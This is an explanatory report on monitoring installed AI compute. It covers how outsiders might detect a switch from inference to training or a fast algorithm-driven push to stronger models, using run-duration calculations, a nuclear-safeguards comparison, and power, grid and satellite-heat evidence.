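# Monitoring installed AI compute and detecting changes in how it is used

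## Installed compute, its use, and two kinds of dash that add no chips

AI systems such as chatbots run on specialised processors, which companies install by the thousand in data centres. A company can use one of these installations to answer users' questions on Monday and train a new model on Tuesday without changing the chips, the building or the grid connection. Satellite photographs and trade records for the chips would not show the change. Analysts who monitor AI computing power, or "compute", rely heavily on such evidence. They can use it to estimate how much compute a company or country has installed, but they learn little about how that compute is used.

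DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, has described a milder version of this switch as routine. *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*, a reprint by the cloud vendor Atlas Cloud, contains DeepSeek's account from early 2025. DeepSeek ran its public service on all of its servers at the daytime peak, then moved some of them to research and training at night, when demand fell. All of this work ran on Nvidia H800 chips, and the company served users with the same number formats that it used in training.

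### What an AI chip does

An AI chip is a processor that carries out a very large number of multiplications and additions at once. The terms accelerator and GPU (graphics processing unit) mean much the same thing. Computing work is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers that may have a fractional part. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second, and a job's size is the total FLOP needed to finish it. Large jobs need many chips working together, so operators connect them into a cluster with fast network links.

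Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert a mixed fleet into H100-equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia chip. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry, describes the conversion in *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026). It divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 comes out at about 2.3, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit measures only peak arithmetic, so it can understate what the chips can do. In *Data Insights*, Epoch AI estimated that capacity for agentic inference, in which a model works through a task in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold.

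A model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, and rules for combining them with an input. Training is computation that changes the parameters. The chips run text forward through the model to predict the next token (a word or fragment of a word) and compare the prediction with the actual next token. They then work backward to find the gradient, which gives the direction of change for each parameter that would have reduced the error, and adjust the parameters accordingly. A training run repeats this cycle many times. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on much less data. Inference is running a finished model to produce outputs, without changing its parameters.

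One chip can do all of this because the forward and backward steps both consist mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers. *Scaling Up Throughput-oriented LLM Inference Applications on Heterogeneous Opportunistic GPU Clusters* (2025) explains that inference needs only the forward step. Training and inference share the main techniques for spreading a model over many chips, but delay matters more in inference because users are waiting. During inference, the chips also keep a store of intermediate results, the KV cache, to avoid reprocessing the earlier part of a conversation. In training, the chips must combine the gradients that each has computed from its own share of the data. Telling the two apart by measurement depends on differences like these.

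Serving and training need not happen at separate times. *DeltaServe* (2026) and *MOLT* (2026) both describe ways to fine-tune a model on GPUs that are serving users at the same time, so an operator using such a system would have no changeover for anyone to detect. Fine-tuning, however, normally takes far less compute than training a leading model from scratch.

### Stock and use

The stock is the installed AI chips, power supply and buildings, whatever the chips are doing. Use is the work those chips are running at a given time. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe the gap between the two in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* as "a large leap from locating a data center to determining how it is used".

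Colossus 1 shows how much a site's use can change while its installed chips stay the same. The site belongs to SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and SpaceXAI's *New Compute Partnership with Anthropic* (2026) describes a single cluster of over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, suitable for training, fine-tuning and inference. In May 2026 SpaceXAI agreed to give Anthropic, a competitor, access to the cluster. Anthropic announced that it would take all of the site's capacity, more than 300 megawatts, within the month and use it to serve subscribers to its Claude models. Musk wrote that he was comfortable with the lease because SpaceXAI had already moved its training to a newer site, Colossus 2, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*. The site thus changed from training for SpaceXAI to serving Anthropic's subscribers, and outsiders know this because both companies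 chose to announce it.

Without such announcements, even well-informed analysts end up with wide ranges. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute each leading developer had available at the end of 2025. For Google DeepMind, the median is about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, but the 90% interval runs from 1.0 to 2.5 million because Epoch AI does not know how Google divides its chips among its AI laboratory, cloud customers and other products. For OpenAI, which has disclosed its power capacity, the median is 1.74 million, with an interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million. Reported figures suggest that OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between research and development and inference. In 2024, a larger share went to research and development.

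### Repurposing and algorithmic gain

A dash is a deliberate, fast push to a much more capable AI system before rivals can respond. An operator could attempt one by buying more chips, but new data centres take a long time to build, so rivals would have time to see the construction. Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* describes companies waiting on "yearslong" construction. Two other kinds of dash add no chips.

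A simple product separates them. The effective compute that an operator puts into a training run each day is proportional to

N × r × u × s × e

where N is the number of chips the operator holds, r is the peak speed of each, u is the fraction of that peak the chips reach in practice, s is the share of the chips assigned to the run, and e is the efficiency of the algorithms, meaning how much capability a given number of operations buys. A count of the stock yields N and r. Repurposing, which means moving installed chips from one kind of work to another, raises s. Algorithmic gain raises e.

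If OpenAI had stopped serving users at the end of 2025, it would have freed roughly 870,000 H100-equivalents and about doubled the compute available for its research and training. Epoch AI estimates that a million H100-equivalents could support dozens of GPT-4-sized training runs at once. It found that final training runs, the long computations that produce the released models, took only a small share of research and development spending on compute at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax. Experiments also keep chips less busy than final runs do, because of gaps between runs, failed jobs and debugging. An operator that suspended its experiments in favour of one big run would therefore raise both s and u.

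Companies already shift chips between projects by internal decision. The Hindustan Times article reports that Noam Shazeer, a prominent researcher at Google, told one of his teams that the company had cut their compute in favour of another project. Epoch AI estimates that much of the world's AI compute is not used by the leading laboratories, and that the global stock tripled in 2025. A government able to direct its own companies could draw on chips that no AI laboratory was using the week before.

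Some of those chips would be hard to reassign. OpenAI and Anthropic also sell access to their models through cloud partners, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* cautions that a developer may lack operational control over that capacity and so be unable to switch it to research. Distance is another obstacle. SemiAnalysis's study of DeepSeek observed that AI laboratories own many more GPUs than they commit to any one training run, partly because concentrating them is difficult. A cluster may also suit some jobs better than others. Tom's Hardware suggested that Colossus 1's mixture of GPU types may have been a key reason for leasing it out, in which case it would be less suitable for a return to training than its chip count implies. The whole stock is therefore an upper bound on the compute that could be repurposed, and the actual amount is probably much smaller.

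A rival that counts chips has to assume a value of s to turn the count into a forecast. If the operator changes s, the forecast fails, and the rival gets none of the warning that new shipments or construction would have given.

Algorithmic gain is harder still to detect, because the use of the chips need not change either. A cluster may be training a model both before and after the improvement, with only the result differing. DeepSeek is again the standard example. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) reports that the company trained its model on 2,048 H800s, while rivals had clusters of tens or even hundreds of thousands of chips. Training took about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which DeepSeek-V3 outperformed. No inventory of chips would have revealed this nearly tenfold difference.

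There are reasons to be cautious about generalising from DeepSeek. Its famous training cost of $5.6 million left out salaries, data, failed runs and other research, as *How DeepSeek Did It* points out. SemiAnalysis believed that DeepSeek had access to around 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, which it shared with its parent hedge fund, High-Flyer, for trading, inference, training and research. If so, the published run would have used about a tenth of those chips. *DeepSeek's Achievements and the Implications for Policy* (2025), from NSDPI, a policy institute at the University of Virginia, credited well-judged hardware purchases and many incremental improvements rather than a single breakthrough. Such gradual gains look less like a dash to people inside the company, but they still surprised outsiders. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) quotes a report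 that senior officials of two US administrations professed surprise.

An operator could also combine the two routes. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes a violator that does forbidden research on a small secret cluster, then carries out the large training run on big clusters that inspectors already monitor, because those hold most of the compute. The secret research raises e, which leaves only the repurposing of the monitored chips to detect.

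### Three observers

The problem arises in two kinds of policy proposal. The first is deterrence, as in Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), under which states would sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance. A state that watched only a rival's stock of chips could see a bid where there was none or miss a real one. AI Frontiers gives examples of both errors, in which the United States could mistake a Chinese stockpile of chips for a surge towards superintelligence when China was preparing a nationwide cloud service, or spies could miss a powerful new model design. The second is agreements to limit or pause training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* discusses a type of agreement that would let monitored chips run inference on existing models but forbid using the chips for large-scale training, which would work only if someone could tell the two uses apart.

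Whether an observer can detect a change in use depends on its access to the data centre, which differs for three kinds of observer. A rival state has none. It relies on satellite images, trade records, the operator's publications and its own spies. The operator has no duty to help and may be hiding what it does. Baker and colleagues class satellite images and open-source information as supplements, less robust than their main methods. They count national intelligence as a main method but call its effectiveness unclear. A rival state can often estimate the stock of installed compute fairly well, but its evidence about use is mostly indirect.

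An agreement sets the terms of access for a verifier, an outside party that checks what the operator is doing. The operator declares its workloads, and the verifier tests the declarations and looks for compute that they leave out. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes doing this without exposing model weights, data or code, since states and companies would otherwise refuse. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes one method, compute accounting, in which operators show that their chips were too busy with permitted work to have carried out a forbidden training run. An operator may report a run of 10^25 FLOP when its chips actually performed 1.5 × 10^25, because they repeated some calculations to save memory. The verifier then has to decide whether the extra 5 × 10^24 FLOP is honest overhead. Baker and colleagues expect that an operator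 could probably circumvent the technical methods, whether built into chips or attached to them, until research on them has advanced substantially.

The third group is cloud providers, along with any government that can obtain their records. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. These providers know which customer has which chips and since when, and they can meter the electricity on their own premises without needing a treaty. But they have this information only about companies that rent from them. Google DeepMind and Meta's laboratory belong to parent companies that own their chips, so no outside provider keeps records of that hardware. A government can also compel records only from companies within its jurisdiction. Rental records show who has the chips but not what the chips are running.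 To learn that, a provider needs either the customer's word or workload classification, which means deciding from measurements whether chips are training, running inference or doing something else.

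## How long a dash on existing chips would take

Classifying workloads, confirming an alarm and deciding how to respond all take time, so a monitor needs to know how long a training run on the existing chips would last. Anyone can estimate this from the size of the run and four facts about the chips.

### The formula and a worked example

The duration of a run is

T = C / (N × r × u × s)

where C is the training compute, meaning the total FLOP that the run needs. The other terms are those of the earlier product: the number of chips, their peak speed, their utilisation (u) and the share assigned to the run. The answer comes out in seconds, and dividing it by 86,400 gives days. Algorithmic efficiency, e in the earlier product, now acts through C, because better algorithms need fewer operations to reach the same capability.

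Both r and u depend on the training run as well as the chip. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) takes 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second as the peak of an Nvidia H800 working with 16-bit numbers, and the H100 has the same peak. For training in 8-bit numbers, it uses 1.513 × 10^15. An operator able to train in 8-bit numbers could finish in about two-thirds of the time on the same chips. Utilisation stays well below 100%, partly because chips wait for data from memory and from one another. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% for fine-tuning and for pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from a large body of text. These values are lower than Epoch AI's usual ones because the H800 moves data more slowly than the H100.

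The best available stand-in for C is the compute used in a past run. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as the largest known training run. Suppose an operator has 200,000 H100s, slightly fewer than the GPUs at Colossus 1, and reaches 35% utilisation. The cluster would perform about 6.9 × 10^19 FLOP per second and finish a run of Grok 4's size in 7.2 million seconds, or about 84 days. With only a quarter of the chips, the run would take about 334 days. With all of them, a threefold improvement in algorithms would cut the time from 84 days to 28.

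Epoch AI's estimate of 246 million H100-hours for training Grok 4 gives a shorter time, about 51 days on 200,000 chips. Epoch AI's two figures imply that the chips averaged 57% of their 16-bit peak, well above Denain and Wu's range. The 57% is an estimate, because Epoch AI derived both figures largely from xAI's public statements, which it calls vague. At 15% utilisation, the same run on the same chips would take 195 days, so uncertainty about u alone gives a range of 51 to 195 days. A cautious monitor would plan for the shorter time.

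The formula also leaves out factors that would lengthen a dash. It assumes that the work divides evenly over all the chips and that the run never stops for a fault. It also excludes the time needed before the run to write the code, prepare the data and move users' traffic elsewhere.

### A gigawatt site and a shorter run

Repeating the calculation for a present-day cluster of about a gigawatt requires a chip count. Epoch AI converted OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 into about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 917,000 per gigawatt. That is a fleet-wide average, and a single site with the newest chips might hold more. A gigawatt site filled with actual H100s would hold only about 586,000, at about 1.7 kilowatts per chip. The power per chip is based on Epoch AI's Grok 4 estimate, which allowed 700 watts for each chip, multiplied by 2.03 for the other hardware and by 1.2 for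 cooling and power conversion.

A training run the size of Grok 4's takes about 18 days on the whole site with 917,000 H100-equivalents at 35% utilisation, and 73 days on a quarter of it. With 586,000 H100-equivalents at the same utilisation, it takes about four weeks on the whole site. H100-equivalents are based on chips' 8-bit speed, so these times are approximate for training in 16-bit numbers.

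A dash to a much more capable system would probably need more compute than training Grok 4 did. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six. A run five times the size of Grok 4's would take 91 days at the gigawatt site, close to the 84 days that Grok 4's run would take on 200,000 H100s. As long as the compute needed for a dash grows as fast as the clusters, the time available to detect one does not shrink much.

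A dash takes much less time if the operator only needs to improve a model it already has. Denain and Wu think it likely that some models sold privately to customers are publicly released ones with a little extra training. OpenAI has also released a stronger model, GPT-5, without a larger training run. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* argues that market pressure probably made OpenAI unwilling to take the time for a bigger run. GPT-5's total development, including experiments, still probably took more compute than GPT-4.5's.

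Improvement runs have no standard size, so this example assumes 5 × 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of Grok 4's compute. If the extra training is ordinary fine-tuning at 35% utilisation, the gigawatt site finishes in under two days. Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the scores it receives, has lower utilisation because the chips spend much of their time generating the attempts. Denain and Wu put it at 5% to 20% in their main text and 1% to 10% in their appendix. At 10%, the run takes about six days.

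The table gives the duration of each run in days.

| Run | 200,000 H100s, all | 200,000 H100s, a quarter | Gigawatt site, all | Gigawatt site, a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4's size, 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 84 | 334 | 18 | 73 |
| Same capability after a threefold algorithmic gain | 28 | 111 | 6 | 24 |
| Five times Grok 4's size | 418 | 1,672 | 91 | 365 |
| Improvement by reinforcement learning, 5 × 10^25 FLOP at 10% utilisation | 29 | 117 | 6 | 26 |
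| Improvement by fine-tuning, 5 × 10^25 FLOP at 35% utilisation | 8 | 33 | 2 | 7 |

### How much compute a laboratory could move

A dash takes four times as long on a quarter of a cluster as on all of it, so the monitor also needs to know how far an operator can raise s. That depends on what the chips are doing now, which AI companies rarely disclose. The best evidence concerns OpenAI. For 2024, Epoch AI relied on press reports that OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute, $1.8 billion on inference and $1 billion on research compute, the last amount spread over several years. Epoch AI puts total research and development compute that year at about $5 billion, which implies that serving users took roughly a quarter of OpenAI's compute spending. Research and development spending was on course for about $9 billion in 2025. Inference spending must have grown faster, because by then the two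 were about equal.

Of the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024, only about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models. The rest went to smaller experiments, synthetic training data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. Denain and Wu used the documents that the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai filed before listing on the Hong Kong stock exchange to test whether other companies follow the same pattern. They compared each company's reported spending over a year with the estimated cost of the models it released about a quarter later. Final runs accounted for 9.6% of research and development compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on a rough estimate for one video model, and it falls to about 12% without that model family.

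These shares suggest how much compute a laboratory could move to a dash. If final runs still took a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2025, and research and development took half of the total, final runs used about 5% of its compute over the year. At 35% utilisation, 5% of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 would need about 192 days for a run of Grok 4's size. The research and development half would need about 19 days, and the whole fleet about 10. A real dash would take longer, because the fleet is spread over many sites. The 5% is also a yearly average of spending, and a laboratory in the middle of a final run may already be using a far larger share of its chips on it.

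Moving the serving half would cut off paying customers, who would notice. Suspending experiments would only slow research and would affect nobody outside the company, so it is the less noticeable way to raise s. But a frontier laboratory uses experiments to decide what to put into its next big run, so it cannot suspend them for long without damaging that run. A company that follows others needs them less. MiniMax's higher share for final runs is consistent with this idea, but Z.ai's share is not, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question.

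The reserve is far larger for a government. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts the world's AI compute at around 20 million H100-equivalents, of which OpenAI used 10% to 15% at the end of 2025. The worked example's 200,000 chips are about 1% of that total.

### How fast better algorithms shorten the run

Researchers measure algorithmic progress as the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability. Published estimates range from about threefold to about sixtyfold a year, largely because researchers have measured different things.

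The lowest estimate, a fall of about threefold a year, comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) treats their paper as the standard reference but notes that its data cover only pre-training from 2012 to 2023. The estimate therefore misses gains from later training stages, such as reinforcement learning, which have mattered much more since 2023.

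A central estimate of about sixfold comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Individual tests of AI models soon become too easy to show a long trend, so they combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 tests into one capability scale. They then assumed that

capability = k × ln(F) + b

where F is a model's training compute, k is the capability gained from extra compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes within three of Meta's Llama families, since the models in a family share a training recipe. The average was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. A model can therefore reach the same capability with ln(F) lower by 0.297 / 0.168, or about 1.77, which is a sixfold fall in compute.

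The result is very sensitive to k. The yearly gain was fivefold with k estimated from the original Llama family, fourfold with Llama 2 and twentyfold with Llama 3.1. Including statistical error, the range is 1-fold to 50-fold. Ho and colleagues distrusted the Llama 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to exclude it. They also assumed that progress is equally fast at every scale of compute, which they lacked the data to test. When they tracked the models with the best algorithms at each date, rather than the most capable models, the central estimate rose to ninefold.

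MIRI's much higher range, 16 to 60 times a year, measures how quickly developers catch up. MIRI estimated how fast the training compute needed to match a given level of capability falls after some model has reached it. For each of 13 score levels on a widely used index, it fitted a line through the models that set successive records for low training compute between 2023 and 2025. The compute fell sixteenfold a year at the median level and nearly sixtyfold in a weighted average. Two models from the Chinese developer Alibaba support the general size of the effect. Qwen3-30B-A3B appeared about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, outperformed it and took about a tenth of the compute to train.

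Catching up is easier than leading because a follower knows that the goal is possible, can read about some of the methods, and can train its model on the output of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude models in this way. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their main estimate, while MIRI included them, reasoning that developers will normally use existing models to build new ones.

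The catch-up method also has biases. Because it follows the model trained with the least compute at each capability level, one mistaken compute estimate can set the trend. Grok 3 was the first model in the data to reach one of the levels, and about a week later Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it with far less compute, a gap too large to come from a week of research. In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* on the forum LessWrong, a critic argued that the result was largely determined by Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, which used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient algorithms. Removing them left the median at 16 and lowered the average to 44. The critic accepted that the figure was well above three, and forecast that the compute needed for one particular level of capability would fall about thirteenfold over a year. MIRI's overall judgement was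 20 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

Other researchers question whether a single yearly rate can describe algorithmic progress. *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports that most of the pre-training gains of the last decade came from innovations that help more as the run gets larger. If so, a small run would gain much less than the yearly rates suggest, and part of the measured progress in algorithms would be due to growing compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* rejects claims by Epoch AI and by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that efficiency has grown exponentially, although its writer disclaims expertise in the subject.

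The right rate for a dash depends on its goal. An operator trying to match a rival's existing model can expect something like the catch-up rate. After a year of progress, a run that would have taken 84 days would take 5 days at a sixteenfold rate and less than a day and a half at a sixtyfold rate. An operator aiming beyond every existing model has nothing to copy, so rates of threefold to sixfold are a better guide, and the same run would take 14 to 28 days. Ho and colleagues estimate that an operator that kept its training compute fixed would still gain about 0.3 units of capability a year on their scale from better algorithms (range 0.1 to 0.5), compared with total frontier progress of 0.55 units. Outsiders would need some way of observing these gains to know which row of the table above applies.

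An operator with few chips to spare may even finish sooner by waiting. The run on a quarter of the 200,000 chips would take 334 days if it started today. If algorithms improve steadily at sixfold a year and the operator waits 101 days, the run takes about 204 days and ends on day 305, about a month earlier. More importantly for a monitor, waiting shortens the time in which the run can be detected by about 130 days.

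### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear inspectors have used a timing rule of this kind for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Its rule starts from the significant quantity, the amount of material with which it cannot rule out the making of a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kilograms for plutonium and 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The conversion time is how long a state would need to turn the diverted material into the metal components of a weapon. In the 2001 edition of its safeguards glossary, the IAEA defines detection time as the longest time that may pass between a diversion and its detection, and says it should correspond approximately to the conversion time. The IAEA uses this rule to set the goals that determine how often its inspectors visit.

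| Starting material | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | One month |
| Unirradiated compounds of plutonium or highly enriched uranium | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium, thorium | 3–12 months | One year |

The goals are looser than the rule suggests. For metal, the one-month goal is at least three times the conversion time, so a state could have finished components before the IAEA was due to detect the loss. However, the conversion times are deliberately low estimates. They assume that the state has already built the facilities, tested the processes and made the non-nuclear parts, and they leave out the time needed to transport the material and assemble the device. The IAEA accepts longer detection times where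 it has concluded that a state has no undeclared nuclear activities.

The 2022 edition of the IAEA's glossary redefines detection time as an estimate of the time available for detecting a step on the path to a weapon, which the agency uses to plan how often inspectors should act. The glossary also describes how the agency now tailors its approach to each state.

Much of this method carries over to chips. The time given by the formula corresponds to conversion time and, like the IAEA's figures, assumes that preparations are complete. With monthly visits, at least one would fall within an 84-day run, but an 18-day run on a gigawatt site could begin and end between two visits. The IAEA also distinguishes abrupt diversion, which takes a significant quantity at once, from protracted diversion, which takes small amounts over time. An operator could likewise hide a run among permitted work by keeping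 s small. On a tenth of the gigawatt site, a run of Grok 4's size would take about 182 days.

Computation has no equivalent of the nuclear threshold, because there is no fixed amount at which a dangerous capability becomes possible. Eight kilograms of plutonium is a stable physical quantity, and the table of conversion times is the same in the 2001 and 2022 editions. Any computing threshold negotiators chose would soon be out of date. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, a table of run durations would be wrong by a factor of nine after two years.

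Missing plutonium leaves a gap in the accounts that an inspector can still find months later, unless the state has hidden it. The IAEA lists borrowing material from another facility during an inspection as one way to do that. Misusing chips leaves no such gap, because every chip is still in its rack. The operator can save the partly trained model, show the inspector an ordinary serving workload and resume the run the next day. Periodic inspections therefore work only if something records how the chips are used between them.

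Unlike a weapon component, a training run also produces usable models before it ends. An operator can stop early and keep a weaker model, or copy a finished one to another site in far less time than it took to train. A detection goal equal to the full duration of the run would therefore be too long, even before allowing for the time needed to confirm an alarm and act on it.

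## What can be inferred without access to the site

A rival state with no access to a data centre has to infer what the chips are doing from external signs. The site gives off heat, may burn gas in its own turbines and draws electricity from the grid, sometimes with rapid swings in demand. The operator's customers may also notice a change in the service.

Heat, turbines and grid demand all indicate the same quantity, the site's electric power, because chips turn nearly all the electricity they draw into heat. A change in power can reveal a switch from inference to training only if the two draw different amounts.

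### Power levels in training and inference

Patel, Choukse and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Power Management Opportunities for LLMs in the Cloud*, measured working training and inference clusters at a large cloud provider, reading the combined power of a row of server racks every two seconds. Training clusters peaked at 97% of provisioned power, the maximum that the provider reserves for those servers, and inference clusters peaked at 79%.

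Single servers reached similar peaks in training and inference, so the gap comes from timing. In inference, a chip draws the most power while it processes a user's prompt and less while it generates the answer. Prompts reach different servers at different moments, so the peaks rarely coincide. In a large training run, the chips go through the same steps together, so their peaks add up.

Suppose a site has 300 megawatts of provisioned power, roughly the size of Colossus 1. By these figures, it would peak at 291 megawatts (97%) in training and 237 megawatts (79%) in inference. An observer who saw the peak rise from 237 to 291 megawatts might conclude that the operator had begun a training run.

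Growth in customers can also add 54 megawatts. An inference site that peaks at 183 megawatts because it has few customers would climb to 237, the level of a busy inference site, as its service became popular, even if no chips switched to training. Only a reading above 237 megawatts would point to training, and to use that ceiling the observer must know the provisioned power quite accurately. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes how Epoch AI estimates a site's power by counting its cooling units. For Colossus 1, the estimates ranged from about 200 to 500 megawatts, compared with a published figure of 300.

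The 97% and 79% figures are also old. Patel and colleagues published them in April 2024, their power record for the inference cluster covers June to August 2023, and they tested servers with Nvidia's A100, the generation before the H100. Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026) found the reverse order in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*. They measured H100 servers at a US national laboratory and used the results to simulate whole sites. A simulated site running a mix of training and fine-tuning peaked at 73% of its rated power, while one running inference peaked at 80%. At a site rated at 300 megawatts, a switch from inference to training would therefore lower the peak by 21 megawatts, from 240 to 219.

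The two studies almost agree on inference and disagree on training. Vercellino and colleagues ran two small training jobs, fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter language model on at most 16 servers and training an image generator with fewer than a billion parameters. Neither job kept the chips close to their maximum power, which a frontier developer would try hard to do. The studies also use different denominators, since one divides by the power that a cloud provider reserved and the other by the processors' rated maximum. The newer result therefore does not refute the 97% figure for a large run, but it shows that an observer cannot assume training always draws more power than inference.

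Vercellino and colleagues also simulated a full year at four levels of occupancy, the share of servers that have work. The table scales their results to a site with 300 megawatts of rated server power, excluding cooling.

| Average occupancy | Training and fine-tuning, average power (MW) | Inference, average power (MW) | Training and fine-tuning, peak ÷ average | Inference, peak ÷ average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
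| 20% | 71 | 78 | 2.56 | 1.79 |
| 40% | 107 | 117 | 2.06 | 2.04 |
| 60% | 142 | 159 | 1.54 | 1.52 |
| 80% | 177 | 198 | 1.24 | 1.21 |

At equal occupancy, the two kinds of work differ by 7 to 21 megawatts. Customer growth that took an inference site from 40% to 80% occupancy would add 81 megawatts. Peak power also rises with occupancy at quieter sites, from 138 megawatts at 20% occupancy to 240 megawatts at 40% for the inference site.

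*LLM-PowerTrace* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) helps to explain why a chip's power level is such a weak guide to the kind of work it is doing. The study recorded 1,788 fine-tuning runs and 405 inference runs on several types of Nvidia chip, with a power reading every tenth of a second. In both kinds of work, a heavier load raised the power only until the chip approached its limit. After that, extra work took longer without drawing much more power, so a fully loaded inference chip can draw about as much as one that is fine-tuning.

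An operator could hide the 54 megawatts with little loss of speed. Patel and colleagues ran inference servers at a lower clock frequency and cut their peak power by up to 20% while losing at most 7% of their speed. If training responds similarly, cutting power from 291 megawatts to 237, or by 19%, would lengthen an 84-day run by about a week.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes classifying chip activity from measurements such as power as "likely difficult" when a well-resourced state is trying to deceive the verifier. This assessment covers data centres that the verifier has already located and can monitor. Baker and colleagues list the related problem of predicting the power draw of a known workload on a known cluster as unsolved, and a rival state knows neither the workload nor the exact cluster.

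### Grid records and the daily cycle

A utility's records would be the most direct evidence of a site's demand, but few outsiders can see them. According to Vercellino and colleagues, large cloud companies rarely disclose the load of their facilities, which they regard as commercially sensitive. The public usually learns only the size of the supply. The Federation of American Scientists quotes a May 2025 announcement by the Memphis utility that Colossus was receiving 150 megawatts and had asked for 150 more, which the utility expected to deliver that autumn. Such announcements appear months apart and describe what the operator may draw, so they are evidence about the amount of installed compute.

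Hourly power records would be much more useful, because they would show how power use changes over the day. Users ask fewer questions at night, while a training run continues until it finishes. *From Servers to Sites* (2026) modelled a site of 240 servers using a record of requests to Microsoft's Azure cloud. Power peaked in the afternoon at 1.19 times the average and fell towards idle overnight. For a site that peaks at 237 megawatts, this ratio implies an average of about 199 megawatts. If the operator switched the whole site to one training run, the afternoon peak and overnight dip would disappear, which would be a clearer sign of the change than a rise in the peak alone.

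A flat load can still have an innocent explanation. In simulations by Vercellino and colleagues, the daily cycle of an inference site faded as occupancy rose, because the servers were full for more of the day. An operator may also fill quiet hours with other work to avoid leaving expensive chips idle, as DeepSeek did when it moved servers to research and training at night. Training sites can also have a daily cycle. Vercellino and colleagues based the timing of their training and fine-tuning jobs on records from a Shanghai laboratory, where staff tended to submit more jobs after 8 a.m. At moderate occupancy, the simulated load therefore rose and fell much as it would at a site serving customers. In the table, the ratio of peak to average load is almost the same for both kinds of site at 40% occupancy and above.

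### Turbines and heat seen from above

Grid records don't include electricity that a site generates itself. At Colossus, the operator had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but the Federation of American Scientists reports that aerial photographs showed 35 there by April 2025. After residents complained, the operator began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October 2025 shows 12.

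These counts measure generating capacity, which is part of the stock. They would be the same whether the site was training models for SpaceXAI or serving Anthropic's subscribers, as it did from May 2026. Whether the turbines are running is slightly more informative, because it can indicate that the site needs more power than it takes from the grid. But they may also be running because of a grid fault, a routine equipment test or a late substation. In the spring of 2025, Colossus was waiting for its second substation. Optical images are a poor way to check, since recent high-resolution ones are expensive and a photograph of a cooling tower does not show how fast its fans are turning.

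Infrared images can show whether equipment is hot. SatVu, a British company that sells such images, says this is their advantage over optical and radar images, which show that a turbine exists, so analysts must guess from smoke or parked cars whether it is on. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* adds that infrared images can show when a new site starts up, or that only one building on a supposedly finished campus is drawing power. These claims are physically plausible but come from a seller, and they don't cover what the computers in a running building are being used for.

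The most prominent published image is a heat image of a data centre in Rockdale, Texas, which SatVu (2025) described as revealing activity inside in near real time. The site belongs to a bitcoin mining company and its chips do no AI work, but an analyst could not tell this from the heat. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* reports that SatVu's first satellite had most likely taken the image in 2023, about two years before its release.

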